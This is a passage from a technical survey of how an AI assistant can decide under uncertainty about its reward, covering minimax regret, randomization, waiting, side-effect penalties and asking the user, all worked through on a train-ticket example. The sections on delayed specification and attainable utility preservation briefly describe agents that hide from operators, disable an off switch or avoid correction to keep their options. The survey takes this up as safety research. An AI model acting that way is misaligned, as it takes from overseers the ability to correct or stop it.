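Maximin is easier to plan for than minimax regret, since a planner can often work backwards one step at a time. Doing that with regret would let the adversary pick a different reward at every step. Regan and Boutilier reject this as too much power, because the user has only one reward function. Xu and Mannor proved in 2009 that the general minimax-regret problem is NP-hard, but it is easy when there is a short explicit list of candidates. The assistant solves one ordinary MDP per candidate to find each V(R), then solves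 a single linear program with one constraint per candidate. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* gives the corresponding linear program for maximin.

Some planners exclude randomized policies. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026), for example, considers only deterministic policies that depend on the current state. But hedging against several possible MDPs generally requires randomizing, as *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) points out, citing Xu and Mannor. In the train example at h = 4 without a pass, excluding randomized policies raises the minimax regret from 7 to 10.

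When the assistant has only a modest number of policies to mix, it can use the Hedge algorithm, which *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) applies to minimax problems. The algorithm starts with equal weights. In each round, it finds the worst case for the current mixture and shrinks each option's weight according to how badly that option does in that case. With I options and losses of at most M, after 2M² ln(I)/ε² rounds the average of all the mixtures has a worst-case loss within ε of the lowest possible. For the two tickets, the pass and doing nothing, with losses up to 14, getting within one point takes 544 rounds. That is far too many for choosing a train ticket, but the number grows only with the logarithm of the number of options.

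### Nondominated policies and the averaged reward

Much of the adversary's work is finding rival policies, and only some policies can serve as rivals. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, define a nondominated policy as one that beats every other policy for at least one reward in the feasible region. Each nondominated policy is optimal in its own zone of that region. Their algorithm starts from any reward, solves for the best policy, finds the boundaries of that policy's zone, steps across each boundary, and repeats until it finds no new zones. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of nondominated policies, which can be very large.

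The feasible region in the train example is a line from the York reward to the Bath reward, and each point on it is a weighted average of the two. At h = 4 and m = 6, the line has three zones. The York ticket is best while York's weight is above 5/7, the Bath ticket is best while it is below 2/7, and the pass is best in between. As m falls, the middle zone shrinks until it disappears at m = 3. The coin also begins to beat the pass at this point, by the same minimax argument that gave the condition for common improvement.

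Oh and Kim observe that some minimax-regret policy is always a mixture of nondominated policies. This holds because their region includes averages of the rewards. If the region contained only the York and Bath rewards, a pass with m = 6 would be optimal for neither and so would not count as nondominated, although it is the minimax-regret choice.

An action can therefore be optimal for the averaged reward without being much good for any candidate. At h = 4 and even odds, a pass that saves 3.5 beats both tickets, which average 3, but it delivers only 35 percent of the attainable saving under either reward. At h = 20 and even odds, a pass that saves 50 pence would win with only 5 percent of the attainable saving. The pass has the highest average because each ticket is expensive when wrong, not because the pass serves either errand well.

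*Robust Markov Decision Processes* proves that a policy that maximizes a weighted average of value across the candidates is Pareto optimal if every candidate has positive weight. This means that no other policy does at least as well under every candidate and better under one. When the candidates share the same transition probabilities, the converse also holds, and every Pareto optimal policy is optimal for some set of positive weights. Choosing the weights then amounts to choosing which compromise to make. Maximin gives a weaker guarantee, because at least one of its solutions is Pareto optimal but others may lose value under one candidate without gaining any under another. A maximin assistant therefore needs a tie-break, such as choosing the maximin solution with the highest total value across candidates.

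None of this sets a minimum for each candidate reward. An assistant that needs one has to check the regret under each candidate separately, because those regrets can't be recovered from the average.

### A baseline that only a randomized policy is sure to beat

*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) gives an example in which only a randomized policy is guaranteed to improve on a company's baseline policy. The rewards are known, but the transition probabilities could be either of two sets.

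| Choice | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 |
| First action | 3 | 1 |
| Second action | 2 | 2 |

The first action improves on the baseline by 1 under the first set of probabilities and by 0 under the second. The second action does the reverse. Neither guarantees a positive improvement, but choosing between them with a fair coin improves the expected return by 1/2 under both. Because the best improvement a deterministic policy can guarantee is zero, Petrik and colleagues conclude that no constant factor bounds the loss from ruling out randomized policies.

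The uncertainty in their setting is about transitions, but the table would be the same if the two columns stood for two candidate rewards. The complexity results carry over less directly. Finding the best guaranteed improvement is NP-hard in their setting, where returns are not linear in the unknown transition probabilities, but a linear program is enough when transitions are known and the list of candidate rewards is short.

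This coin flip is also safer than the one for the train tickets, because the company does at least as well as the baseline under both sets of probabilities, however the coin lands. The coin flip for the tickets can leave the user worse off than if the assistant had done nothing.

### Whether an assistant should toss a coin

An expected-value maximizer has no reason to randomize, because the expected value of a mixture is a weighted average of the expected values of its actions and can't exceed the best of them. At even odds, flipping a coin loses no expected value because the two tickets have the same expected value. If York has probability 0.6, the York ticket has an expected value of 4.4 and the coin flip still has 3. By flipping the coin, the assistant gives up 1.4 in exchange for an expected value that stays at 3 even if its prior is wrong. Whether that is sensible depends on how much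 one trusts the 0.6.

Arguments for randomizing often start from games. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues use matching pennies, in which one player wins M if the two choices match and loses M otherwise. Without randomizing, that player's worst case is a loss of M. Flipping a fair coin raises the worst-case average payoff to zero. This protects against an opponent who can exploit predictable choices, but the user with a train to catch settled on York or Bath before the assistant acted and isn't trying to outguess it. Planning for the worst case is then a way of being careful about the prior, and the analogy with an opponent doesn't show how careful to be.

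The guarantee also depends on when the assistant applies the rule. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2024) describes minimax rules as moves in a game against Nature, which normally has to move before seeing the result of the randomization. If Nature may move afterwards, the incentive to randomize disappears. The assistant can also lose the benefit of randomizing by applying the rule again after the toss. Suppose it tosses the coin at h = 4, with no pass on sale, and gets York. If it applies minimax regret again before paying, the York ticket has a worst-case regret of 14 and doing nothing has 10, so it puts off the purchase. To benefit from the coin, it has to commit before the toss to acting on the result.

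A third difficulty is harm that the assistant can't undo. Suppose that, when wrong, one action has a regret of 1 and another has a regret of 1,000 because it deletes the only copy of a file. The formula puts a probability of 1/1001 on the second action. This lowers the worst-case expected regret from 1 to about 0.999 but adds a small chance of destroying the file. Almost nobody would accept that trade on a user's behalf, because an expected regret of 0.999 can come from either a guaranteed nuisance or a rare disaster.

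The most developed reply comes from research on treatment choice, where a planner can divide a population between treatments instead of tossing a coin for one person. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) defends dividing the population because giving everyone treatment A risks one kind of error and giving everyone treatment B risks the other, while dividing them results in some of both errors but makes each smaller. The paper also shows that maximin doesn't always lead to hedging. If each treatment's effect has its own separate range, both effects could be at their lowest together, so maximin favors giving everyone the treatment with the higher lower bound. Minimax regret still favors dividing the population. In the train example, maximin does lead to tossing a coin, because whatever makes one ticket wrong makes the other right.

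A company whose assistant books tickets for a thousand users in the same position could use this argument. If the assistant tosses a separate coin for each booking at h = 4, the average regret per user will almost certainly be close to 7. But each user's regret will still be either 0 or 14, and the steady average does little to help a user who gets the wrong ticket. *Econometrics For Decision Making* mentions another obstacle, which is that laws or norms of "equal treatment of equals" may forbid a planner from treating identical people differently.

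A single user can also have a divided allocation if the task repeats. Suppose she makes the same journey two weeks running, and the assistant buys a York ticket for the first week and a Bath ticket for the second. Whichever client she meant, she saves 10 once and loses 4 once. She gains an average of 3 per trip, which matches the expected gain from the coin but doesn't depend on chance.

Repetition usually also gives the agent information, which makes tossing a coin less useful. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* describes a one-state problem in which one action earns 1 and the other earns 0 at every step, and the agent doesn't know which is which. With a discount factor of 0.9, tossing a coin at every step guarantees an expected return of 5. If the agent instead adjusts after seeing its first reward, tossing a coin for the first step guarantees 9.5, while picking either action without a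 coin guarantees 9. So the coin adds only half a point when the agent can correct its first step immediately. It matters more when the first step is hard to undo, but that is also when a bad toss does the most damage.

Another line of work keeps the minimax framework but penalizes large regrets more heavily. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) proposes minimizing the worst-case average of squared regret, to reduce the chance of a large welfare loss. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) finds that this criterion still gives the treatment to half the population when the data don't indicate which treatment is better. It squares regret after averaging over the two halves, so an even split counts as having no variation. For a single user, it makes more sense to square the regret she actually experiences. At h = 4, the coin then scores 98 (half of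 14 squared), doing nothing scores 100, and the pass that saves 2 scores 64. The pass lost to the coin on plain regret, but under the squared version any pass that saves more than about 10 pence wins.

Proposals to avoid randomizing directly have been harder to make precise. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) explores penalizing fractional assignments, but finds that a planner could avoid the penalty by interpreting the fraction as a probability. Irrelevant data can also replace a coin. For example, an assistant that bought York tickets for requests arriving in even-numbered minutes would never formally randomize. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye suggested in 2023 that, where several rules achieve the same minimax regret, the planner should use the one that randomizes least. At h = 4 and m = 3, this tie-break would select the pass, which guarantees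 the user what the coin gives her on average. But the tie-break doesn't always select a single rule. *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples* (2026) studies a problem in which every rule achieves the minimax regret, including "always treat" and "never treat", neither of which randomizes.

A random choice may also be hard to explain to the user. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* remarks that randomizing delegates part of the decision to a random number generator, which practitioners may find hard to accept. On balance, choosing at random is easiest to justify when the assistant has no trustworthy prior, mistakes are easy to correct, and no decent compromise is available. The train example at h = 4 without a pass roughly meets these conditions, if £4 is a small price for correcting a mistake.

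### Scale, reference points and the inverse reward design planner

All three rules compare numbers across candidate rewards, so the units matter. The taxi to Bath was a constant added to one candidate reward, and it changed the choice only under maximin. The choice stays the same under expected value because the constant shifts every action's average equally, and under regret because the constant cancels when an action's reward is subtracted from the best action's reward.

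Multiplying one candidate reward by a constant can change what all three rules choose. Suppose the assistant's Bath reward counts five points per pound while its York reward still counts one. At h = 4, with no pass, the York ticket is now worth 10 under the York reward and −20 under the Bath reward, and the Bath ticket is worth −4 and 50. At even odds, an expected-value maximizer that was indifferent between the tickets now prefers Bath, by 23 to −5. The two cautious rules shift in opposite directions. Under minimax regret, the probability of buying the York ticket falls from 1/2 to 1/6, because mistakes under the Bath reward now count five times as much. Under maximin, it rises from 1/2 to 9/14, because the Bath ticket now earns so much under the Bath reward that a smaller chance of buying it makes the expected values under the two rewards equal.

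The assistant can't learn the scale of the reward by watching the user, because optimal behavior is the same at any scale. It could rescale every candidate reward so that the best policy scores 1 and the default scores 0. That removes arbitrary differences in units, but it also erases a real difference if the Bath client does matter five times as much. Someone has to decide whether the difference is real or arbitrary.

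The problem with constants appeared in practice in the planner from *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017). The paper's method treats the reward function a designer writes as evidence about what the designer wants. In its example, a designer tests a robot on grass and dirt and never thinks about lava. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behavior in the tests, so some candidate rewards penalize lava heavily and others don't. When the robot first encounters lava, crossing it is the best action under some candidates but not under others.

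The planner draws a sample of candidate weights w and chooses the path whose lowest score w · φ under any of them is highest, where φ counts the features along the path. Planning for the average candidate would discard the uncertainty that the method had worked out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this rule, called maximin, goes wrong if applied directly, because the robot's choice can depend on the zero point of each feature, which is usually arbitrary. For example, subtracting one action's features from those of every action makes that action score zero under every candidate. The robot will then take that action unless another one beats it under every candidate.

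In the train ticket example with h = 4, no coin and no pass, any of the three options can be the maximin choice, depending on which one is the reference point that scores zero under both rewards. If doing nothing scores zero, as in the original table, the maximin choice is to do nothing. If the York ticket scores zero instead, the Bath ticket scores −14 or 14 and doing nothing scores −10 or 4, so the maximin choice is the York ticket. Likewise, if the Bath ticket scores zero, the maximin choice is the Bath ticket.

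Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore compare three reference points. The first sets the score of the robot's initial state to zero under every candidate, which makes the robot stay put when the candidates disagree strongly. The second uses the average features from the training environment, so that the robot falls back on something like its tested behavior. The third subtracts, for each candidate, the logarithm of the sum of exp(w · φ) over all possible paths. This is a smoothed version of the best score attainable under that candidate, so the method comes close to minimax regret. The training features worked best in a preliminary comparison, though the authors expected the right choice to depend on the situation. A follow-up paper, *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), also lists comparison with baseline features as one way to compute a cautious policy.

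The planner's second setting determines whether it finds the worst candidate reward once for the whole path or separately at each step. In the two-week example, buying one ticket of each kind saves 6 in total under either reward. A step-by-step planner would take the Bath reward as the worst case in the first week and the York reward in the second, score the plan at −8, and buy nothing, even though no single user could hold that combination of rewards. The paper still reports that the step-by-step version was more robust, probably because the sample of candidates was limited. The whole-path version works only if one sampled candidate gives a low reward to every kind of terrain, whereas the step-by-step version can rely on a different candidate for each kind.

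Both versions share a limitation that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. A robot that avoids whatever its candidate rewards disagree about will avoid unfamiliar good things, such as a pot of gold, as well as dangers such as lava.

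## Theory of doing nothing until the reward is known

An assistant that has no good compromise and doesn't want to gamble can wait until it knows more. In the train example, buying nothing keeps both tickets available until the offer ends, whereas buying a non-refundable ticket can't be undone. Waiting also doesn't require the candidate rewards to agree on anything. Doing nothing also provides a reference point for harm, because a user has an obvious complaint if the assistant leaves her worse off than she would have been without it.

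Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) build a definition on that complaint in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. Their baseline is the expected return if nobody deploys the agent, and they call any performance below it detrimental. The baseline is an average over the prior, so whether performance is detrimental also depends on an average. At even odds, guessing the York ticket is detrimental at h = 20 but not at h = 4, even though a wrong guess at h = 4 still costs the user £4.

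### The delayed specification game

Turner and colleagues study an assistance game in which the human is certain to reveal the entire reward function at some random time t and gives no hints before then. The assistant can't influence t. It plays optimally once it knows the reward, so the only open question is which policy it should follow until then, called the waiting policy.

Let R̄(s) be the average reward of state s over the candidates, weighted by the prior, and let V̄(s) be the average of the best values attainable from s. They prove that a waiting policy is worth the average of

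R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γᵗ⁻¹R̄(sₜ₋₁) + γᵗV̄(sₜ),

where γ is the discount factor and the average runs over the revelation time and the states the policy visits. The proof is short. Before time t the assistant's behavior can't depend on the true reward, so on average it earns R̄. From time t onwards it earns the best value for whichever reward turned out to be true, which averages V̄.

The best waiting policy therefore balances average reward now against the ability to pursue any candidate reward later. V̄(s) exceeds the optimal value for the averaged reward by the value of perfect information in state s. Turner and colleagues state the theorem in terms of POWER, a rescaled version of V̄ that leaves out the current state's reward.

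If only one of R̄ and POWER varies between states, it alone determines which waiting policy is best. If neither varies, every waiting policy is equally good.

### A fixed chance of learning the reward at each step

The theorem becomes easier to use when the assistant has the same probability p of learning the reward at every step. The expected wait is then 1/p steps. Turner and colleagues recommend this assumption when the designer knows only the average wait, because it builds in the least additional information. They prove that the best waiting policy is then an optimal policy for an ordinary MDP with reward

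R′(s) = (1 − p)R̄(s) + pV̄(s)

and discount factor (1 − p)γ. With probability p the wait ends and the rest of the task is worth V̄(s). Otherwise the assistant collects R̄(s) and carries on waiting. The policy depends only on the current state, and a planner can find it efficiently, which isn't true of hidden-state problems in general.

For a two-state example, suppose a user goes away and leaves her assistant in charge of some seedlings, which die after one day without water. Under the "keep" reward, she wants the seedlings, and each day they are alive is worth 4. Under the "clear" reward, she wants the space for something else, and each day they are alive is worth −6. Dead seedlings are worth 0 under both. The two rewards are equally likely, and the discount factor is 0.9.

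| | Keep reward | Clear reward | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day with living seedlings | 4 | −6 | −1 |
| Best value from living seedlings | 40 | −6 | 17 |
| Best value from dead seedlings | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 40 comes from watering forever, since 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40. The −6 comes from letting the seedlings die after today. This is a first-step conflict. Not watering has a first-step loss of 36 under the keep reward, and watering has one of 5.4 under the clear reward.

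For living seedlings, R′ = −(1 − p) + 17p = 18p − 1, and for dead ones it is 0. So the assistant should water them while it waits if p is above 1/18, which means an average wait of less than 18 days for her answer. At p = 0.1, watering until the answer comes is worth 2.79, against −1 for letting them die. At p = 0.02, watering is worth −5.88, against the same −1. An assistant that never expected an answer would consider only the average reward of −1 a day and stop watering at once.

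The threshold depends heavily on the prior. If the keep reward had probability 1/4 instead of 1/2, watering would be worthwhile only for p above 0.39, which corresponds to an expected wait of less than about two and a half days. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the prior over rewards is hard to specify.

### When waiting means doing something

If this user's answer is likely to come soon, the best waiting policy is to water the plants every day. If an automatic sprinkler does the watering instead, and the assistant can only pull the seedlings up or leave them alone, the numbers stay the same. But the best waiting policy is now to do nothing when p is above 1/18 and to pull the seedlings up when it is below.

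The theorem ranks states, regardless of whether the assistant reaches them by acting or by doing nothing. Literal inaction is the best waiting policy if, for example, it keeps the world in a state whose R′ is at least as high as that of any other reachable state. A closed shop with nothing perishable might meet this condition. An empty restaurant, one of Turner and colleagues' examples, doesn't, because its staff can prepare for a range of likely orders before they know what the next customer will want, and a kitchen that stays idle until someone walks in will serve everyone late.

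This kind of preparation carries a risk, because an agent that values its ability to pursue many goals may also value not being interrupted. Turner and colleagues warn that such an agent might stop people from correcting it, or wander too far away for them to reach it. Neither can happen in their game, because the assistant's behavior doesn't affect when the reward is revealed. Outside the game, an assistant may have to give up some preparation to stay within reach.

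### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is an older method that tries to keep options open without a prior over the candidates. It comes from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*. The agent has a primary reward R, which may be wrong, and a set of auxiliary rewards R₁, R₂ and so on, which can be random. Write ∅ for the no-op action, meaning that the agent does nothing for one step. The penalty for action a in state s is

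Σ |Q(Rᵢ, s, a) − Q(Rᵢ, s, ∅)|,

the total change in how well the agent could do on each auxiliary reward, compared with not acting. The agent maximizes R minus λ times this penalty, after dividing the penalty by a scale factor. The parameter λ loosely expresses how far the designer distrusts R. The hope is that an agent that preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will usually preserve its ability to pursue the right one too, even if nobody thought to put that one on the list.

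The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses, even though nobody minds an assistant becoming better at the right task. If doing nothing would get the agent switched off, hiding from its operators raises its attainable value on nearly every auxiliary reward, so a penalty on losses alone would let it hide without penalty.

A one-step comparison can still understate an action's effect. Suppose the agent has two steps in which to disable its off switch, and the only auxiliary reward gives 1 for every step it stays on. Disabling the switch at the first step adds only 1 to its attainable value, because after doing nothing it could still disable the switch at the second step. At a discount factor of 0.996, the true difference between staying on and being off is 250. *Conservative Agency* addresses this by simulating several steps of inaction after each option and comparing the resulting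 states.

Whether AUP handles the seedlings correctly depends on whether there is a sprinkler. The figures below use the average reward as the primary reward and the two candidates as auxiliary rewards, and they omit the scaling. With a sprinkler, pulling the seedlings up has a penalty of 36 + 5.4 = 41.4, so the agent leaves them alone once λ exceeds about 0.22. Without a sprinkler, the seedlings die under the no-op, so watering them has the penalty of 41.4 and letting them die has none. The agent therefore lets them die at every λ, even if the user is due back tomorrow.

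The delayed specification game doesn't have this problem. Turner and colleagues show that its solution can also take a form that resembles AUP, with a penalty for reaching a lower V̄ than a no-op policy would have reached. The no-op term is the same whatever the agent does, so it cancels when the agent compares policies, and any other default would lead to the same choice. AUP's default doesn't cancel because its penalty uses an absolute value. Turner and colleagues say they have not derived AUP or any other existing method as a solution to the game. They describe the choice of default as "more of an art than a science".

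### Different defaults give different answers

Researchers who penalize side effects have tried three main defaults, and each fails in some cases. The sushi and vase examples below come from *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), and the door example comes from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020).

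| Default | Situation | What the penalty encourages |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | A conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer | Taking the sushi off the belt so that nobody eats it |
| The world if the agent had never acted | The agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it breaks | Collecting the reward, then putting the vase back |
| The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase | Leaving the door open |

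AUP uses the third default, stepwise inaction. In the door example, the agent receives the penalty for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door. Once it is outside, the vase will break by default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. Krakovna and colleagues favored a stepwise default in 2018, but in 2020 Krakovna, again as lead author, recommended running the default from the beginning of the task. The question remains unsettled. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses stepwise inaction, on the grounds that it never penalizes an action twice or penalizes doing nothing.

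Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, explain why neither choice can be right in every case. It is desirable for the agent to undo a step that was only a means to the task, like opening the door, but not the result of the task, like rescuing the vase. Running the default from the start encourages the agent to undo both, while the stepwise version encourages it to undo neither. Lindner et al. conclude that the problem needs a new default.

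*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) points out that even a fixed default can lead to many different states in a random or chaotic environment, so the paper compares distributions of states.

Two papers on the meaning of harm similarly make it depend on a default. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) makes the default an explicit input, which can be any action or policy. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) compares outcomes with a default level of utility. It finds that its verdicts can change with that level, and acknowledges that reasonable people will disagree about the level in cases such as euthanasia. Telling an assistant to do no harm therefore doesn't settle whether letting the seedlings die counts as harm.

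### When inaction is the dangerous choice

Lindner and colleagues' clearest counterexample is a car on a highway, where doing nothing probably means a crash. Stepwise inaction is especially bad here because it assumes at every moment that the agent has just let go of the wheel. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018 that an agent driving on a winding road gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because doing nothing would always end in a crash that spilled it anyway.

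One reply is to pick a better default, such as following the road. But that requires someone who knows about driving, and it has to be done again for every kind of task. Lindner and colleagues regard safe defaults for continuous control as an open problem. Another reply is to use Marklund and colleagues' baseline, a world without the agent, which is different from a world in which the agent is at the wheel and does nothing. If a person was driving before the software took over, the baseline is presumably that the person keeps driving. This works for a car with a driver, but not for a job that nobody else would have done.

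Krakovna and colleagues reply in their 2020 paper that the default is meant only to separate what the agent caused from what would have happened anyway, not to be safe. Their method gives the agent credit for keeping future tasks achievable, but only up to the level that the default would have reached. They prove that in a deterministic environment, an agent with no task then has nothing to gain by departing from the default. This protects the sushi customer from interference, but it also means such an agent gets no credit for watering the seedlings, which would have died by default. That may be a reasonable way to assign blame, but a user who left an assistant in charge of her plants wanted them looked after.

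### The price of waiting

In the train example, suppose there is no pass, h is 4, the odds are even, and the user will leave her meeting before the offer ends with probability q. The assistant can wait until the last minute and then guess if it has heard nothing. This is worth 10q + 3(1 − q) = 3 + 7q, where 7 is the value of perfect information, while guessing now is worth 3. Waiting is never worse than guessing now as long as the delay itself doesn't reduce the reward and every option stays open.

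Now let the advance fare rise by £d in the meantime. The right ticket then saves 10 − d and a late guess averages 3 − d/2. For rises of up to £6, waiting is still the better plan if

d < 14q/(1 + q).

If q is 1/2, the assistant should wait unless it expects the fare to rise by more than about £4.67. If q is 1/10, a rise of £1.28 is enough to make an immediate guess better. Whether waiting is better therefore depends on q and d, so the assistant should estimate both.

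### Never acting, and the pull of the status quo

An assistant that departs from the default only when every candidate reward favors doing so may never depart from it. Buying either train ticket fails this test, and so does watering the seedlings, which gains 36 under one reward but loses 5.4 under the other. Adding candidate rewards makes this worse, since each one could rule out more actions.

Penalty methods can also make an agent do nothing, for different reasons. In *Conservative Agency*, reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can't receive any auxiliary reward. The penalty for reaching it therefore equals the scale factor λ. A goal with reward 1 yields a net 1 − λ, so if λ is above 1, the agent never finishes. Lindner and colleagues describe the same tendency in chaotic environments, where even ordinary movements change the future greatly. A more capable agent predicts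 more of these changes and has more reason to stay still. Lowering λ gets it moving again, but it may then cause damage that the penalty doesn't distinguish from harmless chaos.

An assistant could instead ignore very improbable candidates or tolerate small losses. Both remedies are sensible, but they give up the main advantage of unanimity, which is that it needs neither probabilities nor a common scale for the rewards.

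Benavoli and colleagues consider another option, letting the human decide. In their model, the assistant can carry out a proposed act x, do nothing and so keep the status quo o, or defer, in which case the human either allows x or switches the assistant off. If she has a single utility function and makes no mistakes, deferring always delivers the better of x and o. No other choice can have a higher average utility, so an uncertain assistant should defer. Suppose x is buying the York ticket, with h = 4 and even odds. Deferring is then worth 5 and buying the ticket outright is worth 3, because she accepts the ticket if she meant York and refuses it if she meant Bath. Deferring stops being worthwhile if the interruption lowers her utility by more than 2. The guarantee also no longer holds if she makes mistakes, and an assistant that is certain of her utility and knows that she errs should never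 defer.

Benavoli and colleagues then drop the assumption that she can rank everything. She has several utility functions at once and accepts x only if it dominates o, for instance by being better on all of them. If York and Bath are two considerations that she hasn't weighed against each other, she turns down the York ticket, with utilities (10, −4), and accepts the £28 pass, with utilities (2, 2). They prove that deferring to her is never dominated if she is rational and the assistant is uncertain. If no option dominates, the assistant stays undecided and takes no action.

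Never being dominated is a weak reason to recommend doing nothing, because buying the York ticket isn't dominated by doing nothing either. The ticket is better under one candidate reward. The choice between them comes from the rule that she keeps the status quo unless something beats it, so the outcome depends on what the status quo is. Suppose a standing order buys the York ticket every week unless the assistant cancels it, and cancelling is free. Cancelling moves her from (10, −4) to (0, 0), which is worse under one candidate reward, so the ticket stays. Whether she ends up with a ticket therefore depends on an arrangement that has nothing to do with where she wants to go.

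The delayed specification game also doesn't cover her case, because it assumes that a true reward exists and will become known. If she never makes up her mind, an assistant that does nothing until it knows her reward will still have done nothing when the train leaves.

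## Theory of asking before the first action

If an assistant does nothing until it knows the reward, it depends on someone else to reveal it. The assistant can ask the user if she can be reached. In the train example, calling her yields 10 − c whichever client she meant, so when c is small, calling comes close to the best possible result under both rewards.

Saying that an assistant has to ask before acting can mean any of three things. The assistant may be allowed to cause only effects that the user has approved, and be unable to complete the task within that limit. It may be required to meet a worst-case guarantee that it can't meet without the user's help. Or the benefit of having the answer may, on average, outweigh the burden of asking.

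The table shows what each test requires in the train example at h = 20, with no pass on sale. Under the rule, the assistant must book a trip but may not buy a non-refundable ticket without approval. The guarantee is that regret, including the cost of any call, is at most 5.

| Case | Approval rule | Guarantee | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds, c = 4 | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| York 99 percent likely, c = 4 | Ask | Ask | Buy the York ticket |
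| Even odds, c = 12 | Ask | No option qualifies | Do nothing |

### When a rule permits only approved effects

*Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) describes a robot whose user wants it to turn off a switch. One route to the switch crosses a carpet and leaves it dirty. Another goes through a room where the robot has to move a box and open a door. The user hasn't said whether the robot may dirty the carpet, move the box or open the door.

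The robot classifies the features of its surroundings as free, locked or unknown, and it may change only those it knows to be free. A safe policy must also reach the goal, since the robot could otherwise satisfy that rule by standing still. At the start, no policy meets both requirements. The robot could reach the goal safely if it had permission either to dirty the carpet or to both move the box and open the door. Each way of dividing the unknown features into free and locked amounts to a candidate reward, so n unknown features give 2ⁿ candidates. A policy is safe only if it is acceptable under every remaining candidate, and each answer about a feature rules out half of them.

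The robot first works out which features are worth asking about. A policy is dominating if it is the best permissible policy under some division of the unknown features into free and locked. If no dominating policy changes a feature, the robot has no reason to ask about it. The method for finding these policies comes from *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018). The robot plans as if every unknown feature were free, which gives the carpet route. It then treats the carpet as locked and plans again, which gives the route through the room. It keeps replanning, locking each combination of the features its plans have changed so far, until no plan changes a new one. In the worst case, the number of plans doubles with each additional relevant feature.

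The robot then asks about one feature at a time. It stops when some dominating policy changes only features known to be free, because that policy is safe. It also stops when every dominating policy would change at least one feature known to be locked, and tells the user that it can't do the task safely.

The order in which the robot asks its questions affects how many it needs. In one of the 2020 paper's examples, both routes change feature 1, one also changes feature 2, and the other also changes feature 3. Feature 1 is free with probability 0.5, and the other two with probability 0.6 each. Starting with feature 1 takes 1.7 questions on average, because half the time that feature is locked and the robot can stop after one question. A robot that picks the route most likely to be safe, then asks first about the feature most likely to be free on that route, needs 2.24 on average.

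Finding the best order of questions exactly can mean working through 3ⁿ states of knowledge, since each of the n relevant features may be free, locked or unknown. Zhang and colleagues therefore score each feature by how much an answer about it would help the robot show either that no safe route exists or that one does. The robot can show that no safe route exists by finding a locked feature in each of the sets {1, 2} and {1, 3}, one set per route. It can show that one exists by finding a free feature in each of {1} and {2, 3}, the smallest sets that would block both routes if all their features were locked. A feature's score is its probability of being locked times the fraction of the first two sets that contain it, plus its probability of being free times the fraction of the second two that contain it. Feature 1 scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.75 and the others score 0.5, so the robot asks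 about feature 1 first.

This score does badly when one outcome is very likely. If feature 1 is free with probability 0.9 and the others with probability 0.1, the score is still higher for feature 1, by 0.55 to 0.5. But there is almost certainly no safe route, and the quickest way to confirm that is to ask about features 2 and 3. Starting with feature 1 takes 2.71 questions on average, while starting with feature 2 takes 2.09. A second score estimates how many questions each outcome still requires and weights the estimates by probability. It gives the better order but takes more computation.

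A robot that already has an approved policy doesn't have to ask, but asking might reveal a better route. The 2018 paper covers the case where the robot may interrupt once, with a question about k features. The robot picks the set that minimizes its largest possible loss compared with having asked about a different set.

None of these methods considers whether the task is worth the questions it requires. The 2020 algorithm keeps the number of questions low, but the agent still asks as many as it needs, even if the user would rather leave the switch on than answer them. A yes or no for each feature can also be too coarse. For example, someone with a cat may not mind open interior doors as long as the outer door stays shut.

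### When no unaided policy meets a worst-case guarantee

Suppose the assistant has promised that its regret will be at most ε under every candidate reward. If ε is below the minimax regret, the assistant can keep that promise only by asking, and only if c is at most ε. With no pass on sale, the minimax regret is 7 at h = 4 if the user accepts a coin toss, and 10 at h = 20.

Regan and Boutilier use the same test to decide when to stop asking questions. The assistant recomputes the minimax regret as the answers narrow down the feasible rewards, and stops once the regret is acceptable. One of their strategies always asks about the reward with the widest remaining gap between its lower and upper bounds, so it needs the regret only to know when to stop. Proving that a policy is near-optimal can take more questions than finding it, so a user who wants a guarantee may have to answer some questions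 that don't improve the policy.

This kind of guarantee is harder to get when an answer makes some rewards more likely without ruling any out. Suppose the user names the wrong client one time in ten. After she says York, the Bath reward is still possible, so an assistant that applies minimax regret again at h = 20 still faces a regret of 10. If it instead commits before the call to buying whichever ticket she names, a wrong answer causes a regret of 30 one time in ten. Its worst-case expected regret is 3, plus the cost of the call.

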